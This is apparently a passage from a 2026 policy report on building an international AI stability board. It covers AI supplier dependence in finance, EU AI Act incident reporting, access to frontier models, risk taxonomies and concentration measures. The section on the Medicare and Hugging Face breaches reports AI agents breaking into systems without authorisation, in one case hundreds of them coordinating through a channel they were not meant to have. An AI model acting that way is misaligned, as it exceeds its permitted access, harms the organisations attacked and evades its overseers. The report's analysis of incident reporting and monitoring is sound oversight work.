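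The substitutability test measures how easily the firm could switch providers. Supervisors could count competing providers, compare their prices and performance, and estimate how long a switch would take and what it would cost. They could also count the firms that buy model, cloud and hardware as one package, since these packages are harder to separate. Public model rankings help compare performance, but they don't show how many months a bank may need to retest its systems on a new model, which is probably the more important number in a crisis.

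These tests have to be read together. Suppose one supplier provides thirty small banks with a chatbot that they could replace in a week, while another screens payments for four banks that hold half the sector's assets and would need nine months to switch. A count of customers would rank the first supplier higher, but the FSB's list would point to the second because it also includes the number of systemically important institutions that depend on outside suppliers' AI for critical operations, and the share of the sector's assets held by all institutions with that dependence.

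In practice, supervisors have little of this information. Only a few of the supervisors who responded appeared to focus on criticality, and they mostly relied on the firms' own ratings. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was examining substitutability in depth. Fewer than half collected their data every year, and none collected it more often. There is no direct indicator of the danger that similar models will lead many traders to trade in the same direction.

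Some of the gaps come from definitions. When a firm modifies a model it bought, respondents to one supervisor may report it as a third-party model, while respondents to another may report it as developed in-house. Other gaps arise because AI developers mostly fall outside financial supervision, and the surveys generally don't include them. A bank can also use a pre-trained model without a formal contract with its maker, so a register of contracts would not include that model.

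The Financial Stability Board summarises the best published figures, which come from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Third parties had implemented 33 percent of AI uses, up from 17 percent in 2022. The three most-named model providers accounted for 44 percent of the providers that firms named, up from 18 percent. Firms rated only about 16 percent of the third-party uses as highly material. In Switzerland, over 90 percent of firms using AI used chatbots from AI companies.

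The British figures suggest that dependence was growing quickly but was still mostly confined to work that firms could do without. The figures are less reliable than their precision implies, because a provider's share of mentions counts a minor tool and a payments system equally, firms judged materiality for themselves, and the data were two years old by late 2026. Still, no supervisor in any other sector publishes anything comparable internationally, so a board that started with hospitals or power companies would first have to write a questionnaire.

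### Reports and requests under EU law

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest legal powers over developers. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a term the Act defines by reference to a model's capabilities. Developers of these models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A serious incident under the Act is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

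A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A first report is due within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

The Code also requires signatories to share information even when nothing has gone wrong. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also keep each model's documentation for ten years after release and supply it to the AI Office on request. Firms that build products on the model can obtain their own version of the documentation within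 14 days.

The Commission can also demand the documents and information it needs to check compliance. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request or answering it falsely. Its enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026, and the first requests went out that month.

These powers would give a stability board good information about models and some about accidents, but little about how much organisations depend on the models. The documentation covers details including how the developer trained the model and how much computing power and energy it used. The AI Office could not learn from it that thirty hospitals in one region schedule their operations with the model. The Act comes closest to addressing dependence in the rules the Commission uses to decide which models carry systemic risk. It presumes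 that a model has a large effect on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there, which gives officials a reason to ask for a count of business users. That count would not separate hospitals from design studios, and it could miss a hospital that uses the model through another company's scheduling software.

### Trade secrets and competition law

A list of a developer's customers and what they use its model for would show competitors whom to approach and attackers which supplier to target. Deployers also have reasons to withhold information, including the fear that a government will use it against them. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, which should make firms more willing to answer but also makes it harder to pass their answers on to an international board.

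*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. Under such a system, national authorities could keep firms' names to themselves and give the board totals for each supplier, such as the number of hospitals that rely on it and how many have a tested fallback. Firms would probably accept that more readily than a central register of names. However, totals hide some of the connections between firms. For example, two hospitals might each list the other as their fallback, and the board could not see that both would lose the same model on the same day.

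Voluntary exchange among developers avoids some of these problems, since they can agree on what to share. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Competition law allows some exchanges of this kind. American antitrust authorities stated in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to cause legal trouble. Sharing customer lists, available capacity and planned release dates is more likely to do so, because rivals could use this information to divide up the market. A public authority can collect the same information from each company without showing it to the others.

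So developers can warn one another about an attack, but they cannot safely work together to identify who depends on them. A voluntary scheme also leaves each company to decide which incidents to report, and the embarrassing ones may be those that outsiders most need to know about.

### Access to Mythos and to unreleased models

National security concerns can shut out even public authorities, as the FSB found with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability prompted the plans for American oversight. In April 2026 the FSB began gathering what its members knew about the model. Tiff Macklem, the Bank of Canada governor who chairs the FSB's committee on vulnerabilities, said he wanted everybody to be "working with the right information" (Business Standard, *Financial Stability Board to share insights on Anthropic's Mythos*). Financial authorities worried that systems outside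 the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model.

About 40 organisations, most of them American, had access to Mythos by May, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026). JPMorgan Chase could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems, but most foreign banks could not. Anthropic had agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely, but at Bailey's request it agreed to brief the finance ministries and central banks that belong to the FSB.

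A central bank could learn from a briefing what kinds of flaws Mythos finds, and perhaps how fast. But it could find out whether its own payment system had such flaws only if someone ran the model against that system. The FSB usually pools analysis that its members have already done, and in this case most members had no way to do any.

Bailey (2026) returned to frontier models in August in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warning that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing the models' development, release and deployment, according to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability Posed By New AI*. He added that differences between countries' laws and cyber defences could themselves become a vulnerability, since firms in many countries share the same technology providers.

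Britain was better placed than most countries because its AI Security Institute had long-standing arrangements to test models before release, but those arrangements proved fragile. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, and told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. A senior American official said the reason was that "they're American companies".

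Washington had reversed its position by 12 October. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would again be able to test models early, but in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* he was cautious about how long any such outcome could last. The institute is the best-funded government body of its kind, and Britain is a close American ally, yet it still lost access for weeks. An AI stability board that relied on similar goodwill could lose access just as quickly, and the agreement with Britain gives other countries no rights.

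The United States and China have opened a separate channel for AI incidents, which Washington announced on 25 September after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Axios and Reuters reported that the two governments also agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could be valuable if, for example, an American laboratory's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese ministry's systems and Beijing mistook the intrusion for espionage. But each government will decide what to share, and neither is likely to tell the other which of its power companies depend on the same model.

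### The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches

The breaches of 2026 show that much can go wrong before there is anything to report. Early on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent (a model that can take actions with software tools) was researching medical spending. It was an internal version without the usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme.

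The agent had no account or password, but it made the portal's server carry out its instructions. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file, according to an OpenAI email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. (Counting the breach in American time and the email in Australian time gives 84 days.) For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia.

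The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The news did not reach the Prime Minister's office, national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute until nine days after the email. Services Australia had not detected the breach itself. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

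OpenAI found the Medicare breach because another breach led it to search its older records for similar incidents. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, coordinating through a message board that they were not supposed to have. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, and then began searching its records.

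Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it but not who, while OpenAI had the records of the attack but had not recognised it. A body that received the victim's report could have asked every large developer to search its records at once. That might have saved a few days, though it would not have prevented the break-in.

### What a standing duty would change

If Australia had required developers to notify a named government office within five days of learning about a breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August at the latest, at least 24 days before it did. The news would also have gone straight to officials who could act on it, saving most of the nine days it spent moving through the government. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. A duty that allowed a short first report, with details to follow, would have removed that reason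 for waiting.

The duty would not have helped during the first 54 days, because a company cannot report what it hasn't noticed. Developers would also have needed to be required to monitor what their agents do. OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during testing, with an alarm if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't, and it told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is only one case and relies on OpenAI's own account, but it suggests that detection matters more than the reporting deadline.

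Searching old data after an incident is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of it. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. A smaller developer might not be able to afford either search, which is an argument for requiring monitoring from the start.

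The EU's existing reporting duty would probably not have helped Australia. OpenAI had not released the model, and the known damage fell well short of a death or a disabled power grid. Even if the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to the EU's AI Office, and the duty would not have required that office to warn the Australian government.

New reporting duties may be coming. Australia is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and Kwon said that OpenAI would support them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). On 9 October the Trump administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). If each country writes its own form,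 a board will struggle to combine the reports. The FSB's Format for Incident Reporting Exchange partly solves this problem in finance by providing a common template for operational and cyber incidents, which can include those involving AI. An AI version would also need to record who supplied the test environment, because several developers may use the same supplier.

OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents did things that nobody had intended. Each organisation learns about its own case, but only somebody with all the notices could check whether the same model had used the same weakness in ten countries. Even a complete set of notices would cover only failures that had already happened, so it would omit a model that thousands of firms rely on but that has never failed.

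## Classifying systemic risks from AI

If a faulty AI model halted operations at a payment company and a hospital on the same morning, a bank supervisor might report a supplier failure, a health ministry might report a danger to patients, and a cyber agency might report a software defect. An AI stability board that added up these reports would count three problems instead of one, and could easily miss that the same model caused them.

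A taxonomy, an agreed set of categories with rules for using them, is meant to prevent this. It lets authorities report the same event in the same terms and lets governments compare countries without first arguing about definitions. The FSB adopted a common vocabulary in 2021 for this reason. Scenario writers can also use a taxonomy to find gaps in their work, such as having five scenarios for cyberattacks but none for a supplier's bankruptcy.

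Many taxonomies of AI risk already exist. Peter Slattery and colleagues collected 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks for the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database first released in 2024. Those frameworks often conflicted, and they sometimes used the same term, such as "privacy", with different meanings.

### Source, channel, harm and bearer

Many lists of AI risks put different kinds of thing side by side. "Market concentration", "misinformation" and "job losses" may look like three separate risks, but one event could involve all of them. A board would need to record four things separately:

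- **Source:** what went wrong or made the failure possible, such as a flawed update or a firm's excessive trust in a model.
- **Transmission channel:** the route by which the failure in one place caused harm in another, for example a shared supplier.
- **Harm:** the damage itself, such as unpaid wages or cancelled operations.
- **Bearer:** the people or firms that suffer the harm, who often had no say in choosing the model.

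The MIT repository covers the source and the harm fairly well. Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. They also assign it to one of seven subject areas, such as misinformation or malicious use. Neither classification has a separate field for the channel, the information a stability board would most want.

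The EU already collects all four kinds of information about accidents. Under the Code of Practice, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a developer that reports a serious incident must describe the root cause, the chain of events, the resulting harm, and the victim or affected group. The developer can provide the root cause after the initial report, since finding it may take weeks. A board could use the same four headings for risks that have not yet caused an accident.

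### Lists built around harm

The widest of the four main schemes comes from a review of academic writing, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024). The team searched three databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three reviewers each screened these, and 86 remained after the final check. The team drew 13 categories of risk from the 86 documents: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare.

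Most of these categories are harms, but "governance" means the failure of regulators to keep up, which makes other harms more likely. "Irreversible change" could describe the result of almost any of the others. No category covers the loss of essential services, although the AI Act passage that the team used as a guide mentions "disruptions of critical sectors". Someone classifying a two-day failure of hospital scheduling would probably have to put it under "economy".

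Uuk and colleagues also list 50 sources of risk, which are more useful to a stability board. Four of them concern shared dependence: the dominance of a few models, common platforms that become single points of failure, heavy reliance on particular providers, and connections between AI networks. But the list is alphabetical and mixes these four with sources such as terrorist access and energy use, and the team does not show which sources lead to which categories of harm.

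The method has several weaknesses, most of which the team acknowledges. The team read the 86 documents quickly to produce a first list and left careful coding for a later version. It searched only for documents in English, and many of those it kept had not been peer reviewed. It also did not judge how plausible each risk was, so a risk's inclusion in the taxonomy shows only that academics have discussed it.

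The choice of search terms matters most here. The reviewers looked for phrases such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact", taking the AI Act as one of their starting points. They did not search for "outage", "contagion" or "concentration". The search would have found a paper about many firms losing the same supplier only if it contained one of the chosen phrases.

The EU needed a much shorter list for its Code of Practice, because every entry creates work for a company. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) names four "specified" risks:

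- helping someone to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or causing an accident of that kind;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- enabling large and sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers of the most capable models who sign the Code must always assess these four risks. They must also look for others. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes this search as a separate, structured process in which a developer compiles its own list from what is known about the nature and sources of systemic risk. The Code lists five broad types for developers to consider: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society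 as a whole.

The four compulsory risks all concern what a model might do or help somebody do, not how many customers rely on it, so the Code can cover shared dependence only through this open-ended route. Its examples include risks to critical infrastructure and economic security, and the possible sources of risk it lists include unreliable performance, the number of business users, and interactions with other AI systems. A conscientious developer could therefore conclude that too many hospitals rely on its model, but it would be judging its own product and would have to know which hospitals use it.

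### Lists built around how finance breaks

In its November 2024 report, *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the FSB named four vulnerabilities in finance that AI could worsen. The first is dependence on third-party providers, of which there are few. The second is market correlation, when firms using similar models or data make similar trades at the same time. The third is cyber risk. The fourth combines model risk, data quality and governance, and covers firms that cannot explain or check what their models do.

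The FSB's list is short enough for a supervisor to use in a meeting, and two of its four entries concern relations between firms. However, it mixes the sources of risk with the channels through which risk spreads, and a board would need to separate them. Dependence on a provider is a source, correlated trading is a channel, and a cyberattack may be either. The list also leaves out the harm and who bears it. The FSB had less need to specify these, since its job is to protect the financial system, but a board covering hospitals and power companies would have to add both.

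The European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee published a more ambitious scheme in December 2025. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, start from five ways in which finance was already fragile before AI:

- **Liquidity mismatch:** firms owe money that creditors can withdraw quickly, but own assets that are slow to sell.
- **Common exposure:** many firms are open to the same shock.
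- **Interconnectedness:** firms are exposed to each other's failure.
- **Lack of substitutability:** a critical service has very few suppliers.
- **Leverage:** firms have borrowed heavily, which magnifies booms and busts.

They then make a grid by crossing these kinds of fragility with eleven existing features of AI and two that may appear later (loss of human control and complete human reliance on AI). They shade a cell if the feature could create or worsen that kind of fragility. In a shorter note of the same title, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) single out five features: concentration among providers, model uniformity, the difficulty of monitoring AI, excessive trust, and speed.

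To illustrate the cell where model uniformity meets common exposure, suppose twelve insurers buy bonds on the advice of AI analysts that all run on one underlying model, and the model overrates companies that depend on government contracts. Each insurer buys bonds from different companies, so comparing their holdings would show little overlap. Then the government cuts its spending, and all twelve lose money at once. Like the ten banks that sold bonds in the same week, the insurers owe each other nothing, but they all relied on the same mistaken judgement.

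When concentration combines with a lack of substitutability, customers can lose a supplier they cannot quickly replace. Suppose a bank screens payments with a model, and a ransomware attack takes the provider offline. The bank has few alternatives, because few companies can afford to build a comparable model, and it must test any replacement before trusting it with payments. Other customers are trying to switch in the same week, and the remaining providers may not have enough computing capacity for them all. A one-day outage at the provider could disrupt its customers for much longer.

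Separating the two cells is useful because they need different remedies. A second supplier would help the bank, but it would not help the insurers if its model overrated the same companies, which could easily happen if both developers had trained on similar data. A supervisor using the FSB's list could record both cases as too much dependence on one provider and recommend a second supplier for each.

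The evidence behind the grid is weaker than its layout suggests. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that they filled the cells by reasoning and by analogy with earlier crises, without measuring anything, and they warn that a feature linked to two kinds of fragility could be more dangerous than one linked to four. Yet they put the most widely linked features first, and their executive summary presents that order as one of importance. (Google's NotebookLM drafted the summary, which they then edited heavily.) The grid also cannot show how much AI adds to uniformity in finance. They point out that this uniformity is older than AI, since risk managers have learned from the same textbooks and the top four suppliers of risk-management systems already held more than half the market.

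### Capabilities or connections

The harm-based and finance-based schemes differ partly because EU law has its own definition of "systemic risk". Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

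The EU takes reach into account, but only for models that are already capable enough. In finance, an institution can be important without being the most sophisticated of its kind. Its importance comes from what others owe it, hold in common with it or cannot get elsewhere. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk contradicts decades of research that located such risk in interactions between components.

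Much of Hacker and colleagues' argument depends on what "specific to" means. Requiring a whole category of risk to be new with the most advanced models would exclude almost everything, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. Almost any risk would qualify if it only had to involve something advanced models can do, such as writing text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this wider meaning but think the law supports a reading in between, under which the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. The Commission's guidelines also support this middle reading.

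False information is hard to classify as a risk specific to the best models, because such errors become rarer as models improve. Hacker and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 invented about 40 percent of its scientific references and GPT-4 about 29 percent. Yet more people may believe false information when it comes from the best models. The definition also depends on which models are currently the most advanced, so a model can stop counting as systemic when better ones appear, even while the same firms go on using it for the same work.

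The gap is clearest for a widely used model with modest capabilities. A hypothetical example is a small, cheap, three-year-old language model that summarises emergency calls for ambulance services in twelve countries. Its developer used far less than the 10^25 computing operations at which the AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. An update makes the model drop house numbers from some summaries, and ambulances go to the wrong address. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so the threshold alone does not rule this one out. But on Hacker and colleagues' reading, the risk itself would still have to be specific to advanced capabilities, and dropping house numbers is not a risk of that kind.

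A definition based only on connections has the opposite problem, because it excludes some serious risks. Claude Mythos Preview would have ranked low on a measure of shared dependence because so few organisations had access to it, but its danger lay in what a single user could do with it. Likewise, a terrorist could use a model to design a pathogen even if no firm depended on that model. The resulting epidemic would be systemic, but it would spread from person to person and could not have been predicted from a map of suppliers.

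The EU's approach also has a practical justification. A developer can test what its model can do before release, but its customers decide later how much to rely on it. A threshold of computing power is crude, but a company can know in advance whether the rules apply to it. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may want such a threshold, to spare small firms or to concentrate enforcement, but object to putting it in the definition. They want the AI Act to define systemic risk broadly and state separately which developers have duties. The EU's Digital Services Act takes a somewhat similar approach, placing duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however simple their technology.

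Their own definition, however, is very broad. It depends on how large the harm is and whether it is collective, hard to reverse and able to cascade. They apply it to large-scale discrimination, false information and environmental damage, and conclude that all three can qualify. A board that used this definition might cover most of the social effects of AI and have little time left for shared suppliers.

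For an AI stability board, the simplest solution would be to replace the EU's "and" with "or", so that a model would deserve attention if it could do severe harm in the hands of one user or if essential services would stop without it. The board could leave most of the first group to the bodies that vet models and concentrate on the second. It would still have to define essential services narrowly enough to exclude widely used email assistants.

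### One faulty update under four schemes

These differences affect how authorities would record a single event. Suppose programmers at 4,000 firms use the same coding model, and an update in early October makes it write faulty code for handling times and dates. The code passes its tests and works for three weeks. On the night the clocks go back, programs containing it stop at payment companies, hospitals and a parcel service. Engineers ask the model to find the fault, but it keeps producing repairs with the same mistake. Most firms take two days to recover.

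The source of the failure is the update and the programmers' trust in the model. The failure spreads through similar code in thousands of separate programs, and it lasts longer because the engineers use the same model for repairs. The harm is late wages, missed deliveries and cancelled appointments, and it falls mostly on employees and patients who have never used the model.

| Scheme | Where the event fits | What the entry leaves out |
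|---|---|---|
| Academic taxonomy | "Economy", with common platforms and over-trust among the sources | The cancelled appointments, since there is no category for lost services |
| EU Code | None of the four specified risks; perhaps a further risk to critical sectors | The whole event, if the model is not among the most capable |
| FSB list | Dependence on third parties, and model risk | The hospitals and the parcel service |
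| Scientific committee's grid | Model uniformity with common exposure, and excessive trust with lack of substitutability | The hospitals and the parcel service |

The schemes differ first on whether the faulty code in this case is a systemic risk. Nobody attacked anything, lost control of the model or manipulated the public, so a developer could sign the Code, assess the four specified risks thoroughly and never consider faulty code. A developer that did consider it could argue that older coding models make more mistakes, so the risk is not specific to advanced ones. Regulators could reply that firms trust an advanced model with more important software and check its work less, which makes the overall risk greater. The AI Act does not clearly settle this question.

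Even after the event, the developer might not have to report it under the Code. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible, and these firms recovered within two days. The developer would have to report it if the cancelled appointments had seriously harmed a patient's health.

The event is easier to classify under the two financial schemes, which also identify the firms' shared supplier as something to investigate. But a financial authority would see only the payment companies, so someone would still have to combine its report with the health ministry's.

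The grid is the only scheme that covers the failed repairs. Cecchetti and colleagues link excessive trust to a lack of alternatives, because people who rely on AI may neglect other sources of information. In the example, engineers who had kept up their own skills would have fixed the code sooner. A supervisor who recorded the event as "third-party dependence" could easily recommend a second supplier and overlook the need for engineers who can work without AI.

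### Overlaps, gaps and revisions

Most people who classify risks carefully accept that their categories overlap. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue published in 2024, presents its categories as an aid to searching rather than as a taxonomy. A board could likewise let an authority attach several labels to one event. To avoid counting an event twice, the board would give it a single identification number and record its source, channel, harm and bearer in separate fields.

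Even with good categories, officials may apply them differently. Hacker and colleagues discuss work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on what they call a convergence problem: a computer scientist, a lawyer and a risk engineer can each use sound methods to identify systemic risks and reach incompatible results, and regulators have no principled way to choose between them. A board could at least measure this problem by asking officials in several countries to classify the same twenty events separately. If they often disagreed, comparisons between countries would mostly reflect who had classified the events.

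Gaps are harder to find, because checking a list for missing scenarios covers only the risks already on it. The Code requires developers to write scenarios for the risks they identify, so the requirement doesn't cover risks they overlook. An "other" category would help if somebody regularly read the entries and looked for patterns. Reviewing near misses would also help, since a new kind of failure may first appear as an accident that somebody prevented.

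The board would also need rules for changing the list. Uuk and colleagues recommend regular updates because new capabilities may create new risks, but frequent changes would make it harder to compare one year with another. If the board split "supplier failure" into "model failure" and "cloud failure" in 2028, it would have to reclassify the old records to tell whether supplier failures had become more common since 2027. It could revise the list every two years, or sooner if a major event fits no category, and publish a table converting old categories into new ones.

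### Who decides what goes on the list

People dispute which risks should be listed because listing a risk has consequences. The Code's list was open to comment from the start, and *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) invited participants to respond to a section headed "Taxonomy of systemic risks". According to Hacker and colleagues, some of those involved wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers to society, while others wanted equal attention for discrimination and other violations of rights that may already be happening. Developers would have found these violations harder to assess and their cost harder to predict. The resulting compromise includes fundamental rights among the five broad types of risk but not among the four specified risks.

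In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) drew a different list of risks from the same law. They asked 76 experts how well 27 safety measures would work against four risks that the AI Act mentions: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Only weapons of mass destruction are clearly on the Code's list too, though the Code's category of manipulation overlaps with damage to democratic processes. Both selections are defensible, since the relevant passage of the Act mentions more than a dozen risks.

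For some purposes the choice may not matter much. The experts favoured the same measures against all four risks, including incident reporting, which 70 to 91 percent of them considered effective, depending on the risk. But the survey covered only measures that developers could take. The eight that the team recommends as priorities include outside audits and whistleblower protection, but none would give a hospital a second way to schedule operations.

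An international board would find it harder to agree on a list of risks. The 50 sources of risk in the academic taxonomy include surveillance, geopolitical competition and the use of AI by totalitarian regimes. If the board decided by consensus, as the FSB does, China could block the entry on totalitarian regimes, and the United States could object to one on the dominance of a few American companies. The board would therefore tend to list only risks that embarrassed none of its members.

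Hacker and colleagues' suggestion for the AI Act might help here too. If the board kept its descriptive list of risks separate from any list of duties, members would have less to lose by letting an awkward risk be listed. They would probably still fight over the duties, but the board could at least collect reports on a risk before its members agreed what to do about it.

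## Measuring shared dependence and correlated failure

Suppose 100 firms each tell an AI stability board that the AI system they rely on has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. The board can add up these figures and expect an average of two failures a year, but it cannot tell whether there will be about two in a typical year, or none for a long time and then sixty on one day. That depends on how many firms share a supplier, which the individual risk figures do not show.

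### Why firm-by-firm figures do not add up

Suppose three suppliers serve the 100 firms. Supplier A has 60 customers, B has 30 and C has 10. Each supplier has a 2 percent chance of failing in a year, independently of the other two, and a failure stops all its customers. On average, 2 firms fail each year (0.02 × 60 + 0.02 × 30 + 0.02 × 10). The average would also be 2 if every firm ran its own system with the same 2 percent chance of failing.

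| | 100 separate systems | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures in a year | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation (the usual spread around the average) | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 13% | 94% |
| Chance that 60 or more firms fail in a year | Practically zero | 2% |

With separate systems, sixty failures would take sixty unrelated accidents in one year. With three suppliers, they take only one, at supplier A.

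The 94 percent chance of a year without a failure also makes it hard for supervisors to judge risk. The chance of ten consecutive years without a failure is about 55 percent, so a supervisor could easily see no failures in a decade and wrongly conclude that the firms had overestimated their risk.

Adding more firms doesn't reduce this risk. If 10,000 firms used the three suppliers in the same proportions, the chance of 60 percent of them failing together would still be 2 percent. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, prove a more general version of this for AI agents that run on a common model. In their mathematical model, part of the expected loss in the worst cases remains however many agents there are. Their numbers are illustrative, so they don't establish how large that part is.

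*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to an FSB consultation by the American advocacy group Better Markets, calls on supervisors to monitor the concentration of models, data and providers across the financial sector. It argues that guidance for individual institutions cannot address this concentration.

### What a concentration index misses

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use in merger reviews. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. For the three suppliers, that is 3,600 plus 900 plus 100, or 4,600. A single supplier with the whole market would give 10,000, and 100 suppliers with one customer each would give 100.

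In this example, the index is proportional to the variance of the number of failures (the square of the standard deviation). Both are 46 times as large with three suppliers as with 100 separate systems. The index is 4,600 in the first case and 100 in the second. This proportionality holds only because the suppliers are equally reliable, fail independently of one another, and have customers who all count the same.

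The index counts all customers equally, though they are rarely equally important. Sixty design studios may rely on supplier A and thirty hospitals on supplier B, and the index would still be 4,600 if the two groups swapped suppliers. It also leaves out how quickly a customer could switch.

Suppliers often don't fail independently either. Suppose A, B and C all rent computers from one cloud company, which has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, and each supplier has another 1 percent chance of failing for reasons of its own. Each supplier's total risk is still about 2 percent, and the index for the model market is still 4,600. But the chance that all 100 firms will stop in the same year has risen from 1 in 125,000 to about 1 in 100. A hospital that uses B and keeps A as its fallback is also much less safe than it thinks, because its chance of losing both has risen from 1 in 2,500 to about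 1 in 100.

A board could deal with the cloud company by calculating separate indexes for models and for clouds. The cloud index would be 10,000. The board could do the same for chips. A chip shortage would probably not stop models that were already running, but it would leave the surviving suppliers without the capacity to take on a failed supplier's customers. Shared software tools are harder to count, because a flaw in one popular program for connecting models to databases could expose the customers of every supplier.

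Firms often cannot say what their direct supplier relies on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which one company trains a model, others adapt it, and a bank or other firm uses it. Nobody in the chain knows all of it, partly because each company keeps some information confidential. Five hospitals could each name a different software company as their supplier without knowing that all five companies had built their products on the same model.

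Tracing which cloud providers and chips AI models depend on helps a board predict outages. It is much less useful for predicting wrong answers, because two models can run on separate computers and still make the same mistake.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They borrowed the term from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is genetically alike. By this analogy, sharing an accurate algorithm is good in normal times and dangerous only when something unexpected happens.

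*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even in normal times. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm. Two human evaluators make separate mistakes, whereas the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

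If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the first two people on one list, so a single mistake near the top can affect both of them. With separate evaluators, the second hire gets a fresh judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy, given two conditions:

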